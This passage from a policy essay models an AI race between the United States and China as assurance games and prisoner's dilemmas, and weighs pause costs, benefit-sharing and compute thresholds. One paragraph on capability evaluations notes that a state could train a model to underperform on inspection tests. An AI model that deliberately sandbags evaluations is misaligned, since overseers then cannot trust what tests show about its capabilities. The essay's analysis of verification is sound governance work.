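| S (holds back alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.8 |

The example uses A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 2. These values and the results calculated from them below are illustrative and do not come from Abraham and colleagues.

Accelerating raises a state's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, whatever the rival does. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the expected gain from accelerating is

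G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the rival is holding back, the state must weigh the gain G against c, because its own acceleration creates the danger. If the rival is already racing, both states bear c anyway, and accelerating brings G without adding to c. The temptation to race alone, T − R, is therefore G − c, while the loss from holding back alone, P − S, is G.

When G is greater than c, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When G is less than c, the order is R > T > P > S. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of an assurance game. In the example, G is 1.2 and c is 2, so the states are in an assurance game.

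The required trust simplifies to G/c, which is 60% here and approaches 100% as G approaches c. Small changes can also turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Either raising A from 10 to 16 or lowering x from 0.3 to 0.1 does this by doubling G to 2.4.

Deadlock cannot occur in this version because R always exceeds P by c. For c to be negative, both states would have to benefit from the added danger, which Abraham and colleagues reasonably dismiss as implausible.

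In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a similar division with a different approach. They model two firms that each develop a technology until deciding to stop for good, where further progress risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low relative to the profits from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, a firm stops if and only if its rival stops.

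### Returns before AGI arrives

A single decision leaves out what states earn on the way. In the repeated version of the RAND model, the states choose a pace in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. Each such round pays interim returns:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State at baseline** | C | E |
| **State accelerates** | F | D |

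Suppose first that each state picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Its total payoff is then its AGI payoff from the single decision plus p/(1 − p) times its interim return. The multiplier is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI, which is nine when p = 0.9 and one when p = 0.5.

Mutual restraint holds if neither state would do better by accelerating alone, which requires

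((1 − p)/p) × (G − c) < C − F.

With p = 0.9, the left side is −0.8/9, or about −0.09. Restraint therefore fails once a lone accelerator earns about 0.09 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. This gain is less than 1% of A, the payoff from reaching AGI first, but it is enough because the accelerator collects it nine times on average and bears the danger once.

Interim returns can also remove the shared interest in an agreement. Both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint if

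D − C > c(1 − p)/p,

which is about 0.22 when p = 0.9. Abraham and colleagues do not discuss this route to deadlock, but it follows from their payoffs and does not need a negative c.

The next table, still with p = 0.9, shows the change from one game to another. A state at baseline earns 1 a round whatever its rival does (C = E = 1), and a state that accelerates earns a fixed premium on top of that (D = F).

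| Premium per round | T | R | P | S | Game | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20 | 16 | 14.00 | 12.8 | Assurance game | 60% |
| 0.05 | 15.65 | 16 | 14.45 | 12.8 | Assurance game | 83% |
| 0.15 | 16.55 | 16 | 15.35 | 12.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.30 | 17.90 | 16 | 16.70 | 12.8 | Deadlock | None is enough |

If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round (p = 0.5), the two limits rise to 0.8 and 2. Commercial returns therefore matter less when AGI is nearer, because fewer rounds remain to collect them. In this example, a government that expects AGI soon has more reason to accept mutual restraint than one that expects it much later, even if both fear it equally.

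A high p makes cooperation easier only when G exceeds c, which qualifies the conclusion by Abraham and colleagues that a high p helps. If c were 1, restraint would have to yield 0.2 more per round than lone racing when p = 0.5, but only 0.02 more when p = 0.9. When c exceeds G, as in the main example, a high p makes restraint harder to sustain.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence on how people behave when racing has the higher payoff in every round. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. In each round, each player received 1 if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player received 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These are deadlock payoffs, and the only reason to hold back was the risk of a setback at the end,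 which grew with each unsafe choice.

Participants often chose unsafe development even when that risk could reach 90%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the effects the researchers had predicted failed to appear. The setback fell only on the player who had taken the risk, whereas c falls on both states, so the experiment is a poor test of how people respond to a shared danger. It is more useful as evidence that players respond to an opponent's racing by racing themselves, which makes punishment possible.

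### Punishment and the end of the race

So far the model has assumed that when one state accelerates alone, its rival cannot change course. If the rival can respond, the two states can sustain restraint with the threat already described for repeated play, that after one breach both will race permanently. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat works if players give the next round at least (T − R)/(T − P) as much weight as the present one. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of repeated games between people and an AI, uses this condition, which gives the one third in the earlier example. The threat also depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last. If the players know, they will both race in the last round, since no punishment can follow. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before it, and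 so on back to the first.

AGI changes the calculation because its arrival ends the game. In the RAND model, grim trigger sustains restraint if

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D).

If interim returns are the same at either pace, this reduces to c > (1 − p)G. A state that breaches the agreement has better odds of coming first only if AGI arrives in that same round, which happens with probability 1 − p. From the next round on, its rival races too, so the odds are even again and both states face the danger.

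The threat can be powerful when AGI is far away. When c = 1 and G = 1.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat sustains restraint unless the chance of AGI arriving in a given round exceeds 83%. A larger prize weakens the threat considerably. If A were 34 instead of 10, G would be 6, and the threat would sustain restraint only while that chance was below about 17%.

For the main example, with c = 2 and a fixed premium for accelerating, the limits on the premium are as follows:

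| Chance of AGI in a round | Restraint holds without punishment | Restraint holds with grim trigger | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 0.09 | Up to 0.21 | Above 0.22 |
| 50% | Up to 0.80 | Up to 1.40 | Above 2.00 |
| 90% | Up to 7.20 | Up to 8.28 | Above 18.00 |

Between the first limit and the last, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger can sustain restraint in a share of that range equal to p, the probability that there will be another round in which to punish. That share is nine tenths when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, and one tenth when the chance is 90%. In deadlock the threat is useless, because both states prefer the punishment to restraint.

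Once one state has AGI, its rival can no longer take away its first-mover advantage by accelerating, so a breach close to the end may go unpunished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of investment under uncertainty, where verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final breakout stage less stable.

Slow detection has much the same effect as being close to the finish. If the rival needs n rounds to notice a breach and respond, AGI might arrive during those n rounds, while the cheater has the better odds. The share of the range in which punishment can sustain restraint then falls from p to pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and a delay of four rounds, it falls from 90% to 66%.

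*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies such delays in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately and the danger is moderate, grim trigger can keep both at the safe pace whenever they prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

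If the firms can hide their latest systems for a fixed period, cheating becomes more attractive. Suppose the safe pace is half the maximum speed and progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that races in secret will be ahead by three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. If the delay is long enough, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating, unless the danger is so great that keeping to the safe pace is worthwhile anyway. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. However, their model has no finish line, so it probably overstates how effective punishment would be in a race to AGI.

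Repetition does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, and so do "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI breakthroughs. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time.

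### What the RAND model assumes

Abraham and colleagues treat the two states as identical and give them the same beliefs about the payoffs. Neither assumption is safe for the United States and China. Suppose G is 1.2 for both states, but one puts c at 2 and the other at 1. The more worried state is in an assurance game. The less worried one is in a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round it will race whatever the other does. If the worried state knows this, it will race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the identical states with a frontrunner and a laggard. For some parameter values, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

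The model also assumes that AGI will arrive and that acceleration does not bring it sooner. The two states therefore lose none of A or B by holding back, so the model fits an agreement on pace reasonably well but fits a ban poorly. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats restraint as nobody building the system at all. It finds that the game becomes deadlock when catastrophe is unlikely enough and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

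If a ban in the example likewise means no AGI, and a world without AGI is worth 0, R falls from 7 to 0 while P remains 5, so the states are in deadlock. Both would prefer the ban to a race only if c exceeded 7. A state that broke the ban would be the only developer and would get 10 − c, so the game would be an assurance game only if c exceeded 10.

The model may also make restraint look harder than it is by assuming that the cost c is the same whether one state accelerates or both do, so a state that holds back alone does nothing to reduce the danger. If c were 3 when both states raced but still 2 when only one did, P would fall from 5 to 4 and the required trust from 60% to 20%. If c were 3.5 when both raced, holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to race.

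Finally, in the model, firms do what their governments choose. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the real race also involves private companies and other states. A government could prefer mutual restraint and trust its rival's intentions, yet still be unable to keep its own side of the agreement.

### Where the four reasons enter

The four reasons to doubt that AI restraint has the same payoffs as nuclear restraint affect different parts of the model, as does the opposing argument about loss of control.

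| Argument | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interim returns | F − C and D − C rise | A prisoner's dilemma, then deadlock |
| No clear threshold | Detection takes more rounds, and each state is less sure of its rival | Weaker punishment and less trust |
| Private firms | Firms' own payoffs replace those of the state | Racing may pay for a firm when it does not pay for its country |
| First-mover advantage | A − B rises and x falls | G rises, and with it the required trust |
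| Loss of control | c rises | The assurance game returns if c becomes large enough |

The model has no separate term for firms. A firm that decided for itself would weigh its profits against its share of c, which could be far less than the cost to the country.

In the main example with p = 0.9, an interim premium of 0.09 a round is enough to end the assurance game. A rise in A from 10 to 14 or a fall in c from 2 to 1.2 would also end it. The reasons add up, so a greater danger has to outweigh all of them together. With a premium of 0.3 a round, c would have to rise from 2 to more than 3.9 to restore the assurance game, or to more than 4.7 if A were also 14.

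## Economic and scientific gains that restraint would give up

In the RAND model, a small extra return from racing can end an assurance game if a state receives it round after round. The size of that return depends on what the state would give up by holding back. A state that forgoes nuclear weapons gives up very little, because it can still have almost all the civilian benefits of nuclear technology.

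### Nuclear energy without the bomb

Article IV of the NPT gives every member an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as it keeps its promises about weapons. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only about weapons. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), they began revising the draft in 1967, after other states, some of them capable of building a bomb, demanded something in return for agreeing not to have one.

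A country can forgo nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power and nuclear medicine. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. Japan, South Korea, Spain and Sweden all generate electricity from such reactors under international inspection. Doctors use the radioactive isotope technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year, and much of the supply starts in research reactors in the Netherlands, Belgium, Australia and South Africa. None of these countries has nuclear weapons of its own, and building them would not produce more electricity or isotopes.

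The exceptions are enrichment and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel), because each can supply either reactors or bombs. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, explains that Article IV neither recognises a right to enrich nor forbids enrichment, so members still argue about it.

A state can give up uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing without losing much. South Korea runs more than twenty reactors on uranium that other countries enrich. The United Arab Emirates renounced both activities in a 2009 agreement with the United States and now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors. Such states mainly lose independence from foreign suppliers.

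States can have civilian nuclear technology with or without a bomb, so its value adds the same amount to T, R, P and S and leaves the required trust unchanged. But suppliers can also make it a reward for restraint. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers would help only states that joined non-proliferation agreements. Suppose such help is worth 0.5 in the first assurance game, where T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. The payoffs for restraint, R and S, each rise by 0.5, and the required trust falls from 67% to 50%.

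A technology that adds 0.5 only to the payoffs of states that race has the opposite effect. It raises T and P, which increases the required trust to 83%. With a larger gain, the game would no longer be an assurance game, as happens in the RAND model.

### One model for many uses

Restraint on frontier AI would give up commercial and scientific gains, because the same general-purpose model can serve commerce, science and defence. Stafford and Trager point out that "almost building a weapon has little value", whereas AI research has immediate benefits in work as varied as defence and grading homework. A state can stop just short of a bomb without losing a commercial product, but a state that stops AI development at any point gives up the products that the next model would have made possible.

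A model that can find flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an intruder break in. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, built on the company's general-purpose Gemini models, has a wider range of uses. In 2025 it found a way to multiply small matrices that improved on a 1969 method. It also freed 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A ban on using AI to speed up AI development would be hard to write without also restricting the first two uses.

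Some scientific gains are easier to separate from the capabilities that restraint would target. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists can use its predictions for about 200 million of them for free. It cannot write software or plan a military operation, so a limit on general-purpose models could exempt it. But much of the newer work in mathematics and software comes from general-purpose models.

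A more promising division is between using existing models and training new ones. Both need large numbers of chips, but a developer can serve customers with a finished model for years without building a stronger one. If restraint applied only to training, it would give up only the gains that depend on new models.

### Gains so far and gains forecast

Most of the measured effect on the American economy still comes from building data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main macroeconomic model to estimate that the building boom alone had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. The spending was much larger, but about three quarters of the increase went on imports, which do not add to American output. Including the stock market boom brings the estimated effect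 to about 0.6%.

Those figures leave out any gain in productivity, which is the main reason to want the technology. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes such gains are beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far. They report that adoption is growing quickly but most firms use AI very little or not at all. They think the recent rise in American productivity probably has older causes.

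Economists disagree about the direction of recent changes in productivity. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Furman's view that AI may have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. It also quotes Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who calculates that the efficiency with which American firms use labour and equipment together fell in 2026.

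The developers' sales have grown far faster than these effects. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $81 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Annualised revenue extends a short period's sales over a full year, and the two companies may calculate it differently.

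Together the two figures come to about $130 billion, or 0.4% of US GDP, though many of the customers are abroad. Revenue is also a poor measure of national gain, because it includes money that the developers pass on to chipmakers and power companies and leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.

Some scientific gains do not appear in these figures. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions without paying for them. In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond AlphaEvolve's results and solved problems that had been open for decades. A proof or a protein structure remains available even if nobody trains another model. The medical benefits take longer, since a drug based on a predicted structure still has to go through clinical trials. Radiologists already use AI to read scans, and Mihov says hospitals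 want more radiologists as a result, because each can handle many more images.

In July 2026 Furman forecast that American productivity growth would rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and rejected the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict. Investors seem to expect much more than the gains so far. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power. A projection in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* puts the cost of the whole AI building programme at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. This spending will be worthwhile only if much larger benefits follow.

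### What a pause would cost

If developers stopped training more capable models, businesses could keep adopting the ones they have. Furman thinks businesses use only a fraction of what existing models can do, and that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large productivity gains from them. Much of the improvement he forecasts might therefore still happen during a pause.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a one-year pause delayed all of AI's boost to productivity growth. Growth would stay at 1.5% for another year instead of rising to 2.5%, leaving output about 1% lower. At the current size of the American economy, that is about $340 billion a year until the delayed gains caught up. If AI would otherwise have raised growth to 10%, the same delay would cost more than eight times as much.

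Economic growth would also slow if the data centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains. In Furman's simulation, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That falls well short of a recession. A pause on training would not necessarily stop all construction, since developers would still need chips to serve a growing number of customers.

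*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what those customers would lose. In the model, a leading developer divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Its computing power doubles every six months. After a one-year pause in capability research, it has four times as much, so the research that would have taken half its computing power a year earlier now takes an eighth. Each later model then arrives exactly one year late, and the developer can use the rest of its computing power for customers or safety.

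Customers can even gain during such a pause. In Gan's formula, the monthly value customers get from a given model rises with the square root of the computing power used to serve them. If their share of total computing power stays the same, a year of growth in that total doubles the value they get from the same model. They miss only the further gain from better models.

That result depends on computing power growing as fast during a pause as it would have otherwise. Investors who are paying for chips in the hope of much better models might buy fewer if governments announced a long pause. The developer would then have less spare capacity when the pause ended and take longer to catch up.

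Safety research can also take computing power away from customers. Gan's strictest policy puts all computing power into safety research at first, and later whatever the developer can spare. Customers get nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Under a milder policy, with 7.5 months of concentrated safety research, they lose 4.1% over five years. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 8% under the strictest policy, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan bases the 75% on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

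If Furman's forecast is right, a limit on only the most capable new systems would give up less than a full pause, because ordinary business uses could continue. But forecasts of larger gains usually assume that AI will take over scientific research and improve itself. A ban on systems that can do this would give up most of the gains in those forecasts.

Delay also harms people, including patients who die waiting for a treatment that arrives a year late. A country that paused alone would also lose customers to its rivals, whereas a mutual pause would leave each country's market share largely unchanged.

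### Weighing growth against catastrophe

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford asks how much risk of human extinction faster growth would justify. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by a proportion g and brings a probability δ of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

v < g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, which makes v about 6.

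With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI. How long it should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer:

| Value of extra consumption | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
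| Falls faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5 and society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones made up both levels of risk for illustration. The results are more useful for showing how sharply the answer changes than for choosing a policy.

The condition is much stricter under Furman's forecast. If AI adds only one percentage point to annual growth, using it is worthwhile only if the risk is below one in 600 a year, compared with about one in 60 if it adds ten. AI that adds less to growth would probably also be safer. Jones notes that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the futures where it raises living standards most. A government that uses the most optimistic forecasts to argue against a pause therefore cannot consistently use the most modest ones to dismiss the danger.

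The main exception in Jones's analysis is medicine. Once people are rich, more consumption adds little to their welfare, but a longer life still adds a great deal. If AI greatly reduced deaths from disease, a large risk of extinction could be worth accepting even for otherwise cautious people. The strongest economic argument against a long pause would then depend on medical forecasts, which are hard to check.

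For shorter pauses, the same values tend to favour caution. Jones uses about $10 million as the value that Americans place on a life. Suppose that Gan's strictest policy cost people 13% of all their consumption for five years, not just of their AI services. Each person would lose about $26,000. At Jones's figure, the policy would be worth that loss if it reduced each person's chance of being killed by about a quarter of a percentage point. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of Jones's paper, finds that some pause is optimal under certain assumptions about risk and preferences, after a 2025 correction of an error.

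These calculations are about what humanity as a whole should do. They can give a government reason to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R above P), but the government may still believe it would get a larger share of the gains by racing alone.

### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

States would have less reason to race for AI if they could get its benefits without racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a bargain of this kind, with the NPT as its precedent. In the paper's model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one is ahead. Research costs money, yields discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Any discovery might produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that permanently benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other.

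Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing supply of tested technology without paying for the research. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

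A discovery is worth α per period to a state if it is the only one that has it, and α/2 to each state once both have it. The leader therefore loses α/2 in every later period for each discovery it shares. It will share only to avoid something worse, such as losing the race or being harmed by the laggard's accidents.

When near-term gains are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, though it may need a share of the leader's technology in return. When the gains are larger, even a distant laggard wants to keep racing. The leader may then share its technology only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its lead, and the laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to prefer the deal to trying to win. In one numerical example, both sides accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race, and when it is three or more,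 the leader prefers not to share.

If near-term gains are too large compared with the expected harm from accidents, the bargain fails whatever the gap. The growth in developers' revenues is therefore a bad sign for benefit-sharing, although the small productivity gains so far suggest that a bargain might be easier now than later. Higher stakes at the end of the race can make agreement easier, because the leader then has more to fear from a close race. In the example, reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 made the leader unwilling to share at any gap.

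Stafford and Trager also consider paying the laggard in cash, but the gap widens while the laggard is idle. Once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race.

This remedy also strengthens a rival, because if the agreement breaks down, the laggard keeps what it has learned and resumes from a better position than waiting alone would have given it. The leader could instead offer access to its models over the internet and keep the methods behind them to itself. That would help the laggard's firms and hospitals more than its AI researchers, but the leader could withdraw access at any time, and the laggard's threat to resume racing would weaken as it fell further behind.

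The NPT's record on this point is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue and acquire weapons. They also cite evidence that NPT membership made states less likely to start a weapons programme, and that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join. Inspectors could at least monitor the material that mattered most for a bomb, whereas in AI the shared knowledge may itself be a step towards the system that the laggard has promised not to build.

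The United States and China fit the model only loosely. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, which may be close enough for the leader to want a deal. But China already produces many of the cheaper models that compete with Anthropic's, so American firms can offer China fewer benefits that it couldn't obtain itself. The bargain would also require China to let the United States reach transformative AI first, and Salib doubts that China would accept permanent second place. Even if it did, only China would hold back, while the United States would keep working towards transformative AI, with whatever risk of losing control that involved.

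## No equivalent of a first weapon: thresholds and detection

Stafford and Trager's bargain, like any restraint that depends on a rival's restraint, lasts only while each side can see that the other is keeping to it. The two states need a line that both recognise, and each must find out early enough to respond if the other crosses it.

Let b be the time a cheating state takes to get from the line to the weapon, d the time before its rival notices, and r the time the rival then needs to build its own. The cheater has a monopoly for

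d + r − b,

or none at all if that is below zero. Suppose the cheater needs two years, and its rival notices after one year and needs five more to catch up. The monopoly then lasts four years, and with the payoffs used earlier for nuclear rivals the required trust is 42%. Between two equally advanced states, r and b are about the same, so the monopoly lasts as long as the delay in noticing.

### The nuclear line

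The NPT sets one very clear threshold. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Explosions are hard to hide. The Soviet Union kept quiet about its first test on 29 August 1949, but five days later an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific. When North Korea exploded a device of less than a kiloton in 2006, seismic stations around the world recorded it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that a detonation is also the established way for a state to prove it has the bomb.

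By the time of a test, however, the state already has a weapon. The IAEA therefore watches the material. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. How soon inspectors should notice a missing significant quantity depends on how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts:

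| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

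A state that already had separated plutonium could finish a bomb before the inspectors raised the alarm. But its lead over an equally advanced rival would be short. In the earlier example, the required trust is only 11% even if the monopoly lasts a year.

The accounting has a margin of error too. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that flow would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also need cameras and seals.

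### Stopping just short of a weapon

States can get very close to a bomb without openly crossing a line. NPT members without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". A state can also build a bomb without testing it. South Africa built its six bombs without a full test, and the United States had not tested the uranium design it dropped on Hiroshima.

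Most of the work of enriching uranium also comes early. A plant that has made reactor fuel at 5% has done about two thirds of the work of reaching 90%. At 20% it has done almost nine tenths of the work, and at 60% it has done more than 95%. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The 2015 nuclear agreement had aimed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for one bomb. Ten years later, American defence intelligence put the time at probably less than a week, though building a working weapon would have taken longer.

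Japan keeps 8 to 9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, more than a thousand significant quantities, but few governments are alarmed. They judge Japan mainly by its record, its openness to inspectors and its alliance with the United States. The size of a stockpile alone is weak evidence of whether a state means to build a bomb.

Specialists call this position nuclear latency. A state that could build a bomb in a few months gives its rivals less warning, but it also loses less by waiting if its own warning comes late, because it can soon match a rival that breaks out.

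The nuclear threshold is blurred, with warning signs at several stages, and AI could have those too. The greater difficulty for AI is finding something to measure. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

### Training compute

The threshold usually proposed for AI is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Developers can estimate the total before they start, and large totals require thousands of specialised chips that others can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats such thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. It also notes disagreement over whether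 to count only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, or to add the computing used to improve and run the model afterwards.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter limit. Its draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

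Any fixed limit on compute becomes looser with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold saving each year. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the saving was about sixfold. The table shows what happens to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

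| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold saving | Operations needed, sixfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

A model that now needs a hundred times the draft agreement's limit would fit under it in about two and a half years at the faster rate, or a little over four years at the slower rate.

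Governments could lower the limit every year, but would then have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the threefold rate. Their draft would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, a measure they dislike but consider necessary.

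Some frontier models are already hard to identify by their compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and later training combined. A company can apparently advance the frontier without training a model that meets California's threshold for a frontier model.

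backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips might become dangerous sooner than the designers of those agreements had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the largest to have used more. The total for one training run also leaves out the experiments that made it efficient. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a small group with a few thousand chips could not necessarily have produced the same models.

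### Capability evaluations

Governments could instead base the threshold on what a model can do. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments. In many commitments of this kind, a developer promises to take precautions, or stop, if tests reveal a certain capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, pointed out that these promises rely on accurate evaluations and warned that evaluations were not on track to fill that role. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests combining many tests into a single index and keeping some of them private so that developers cannot train for them.

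A test can show that a model has a capability much more easily than it can show that a state has no such model. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can prove a capability by demonstrating it but needs a great deal of evidence of different kinds to prove that it lacks one. A cheating government could submit a weaker model for testing, or train a strong one to do badly.

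Timing is also a problem, because inspectors can test only a model that already exists. If they find a forbidden capability, the state already has it, so b is zero in the monopoly formula. For this reason, the draft agreement stops development before training. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would also have to control how its owners ran it, which would be far more invasive.

### Pretraining loss

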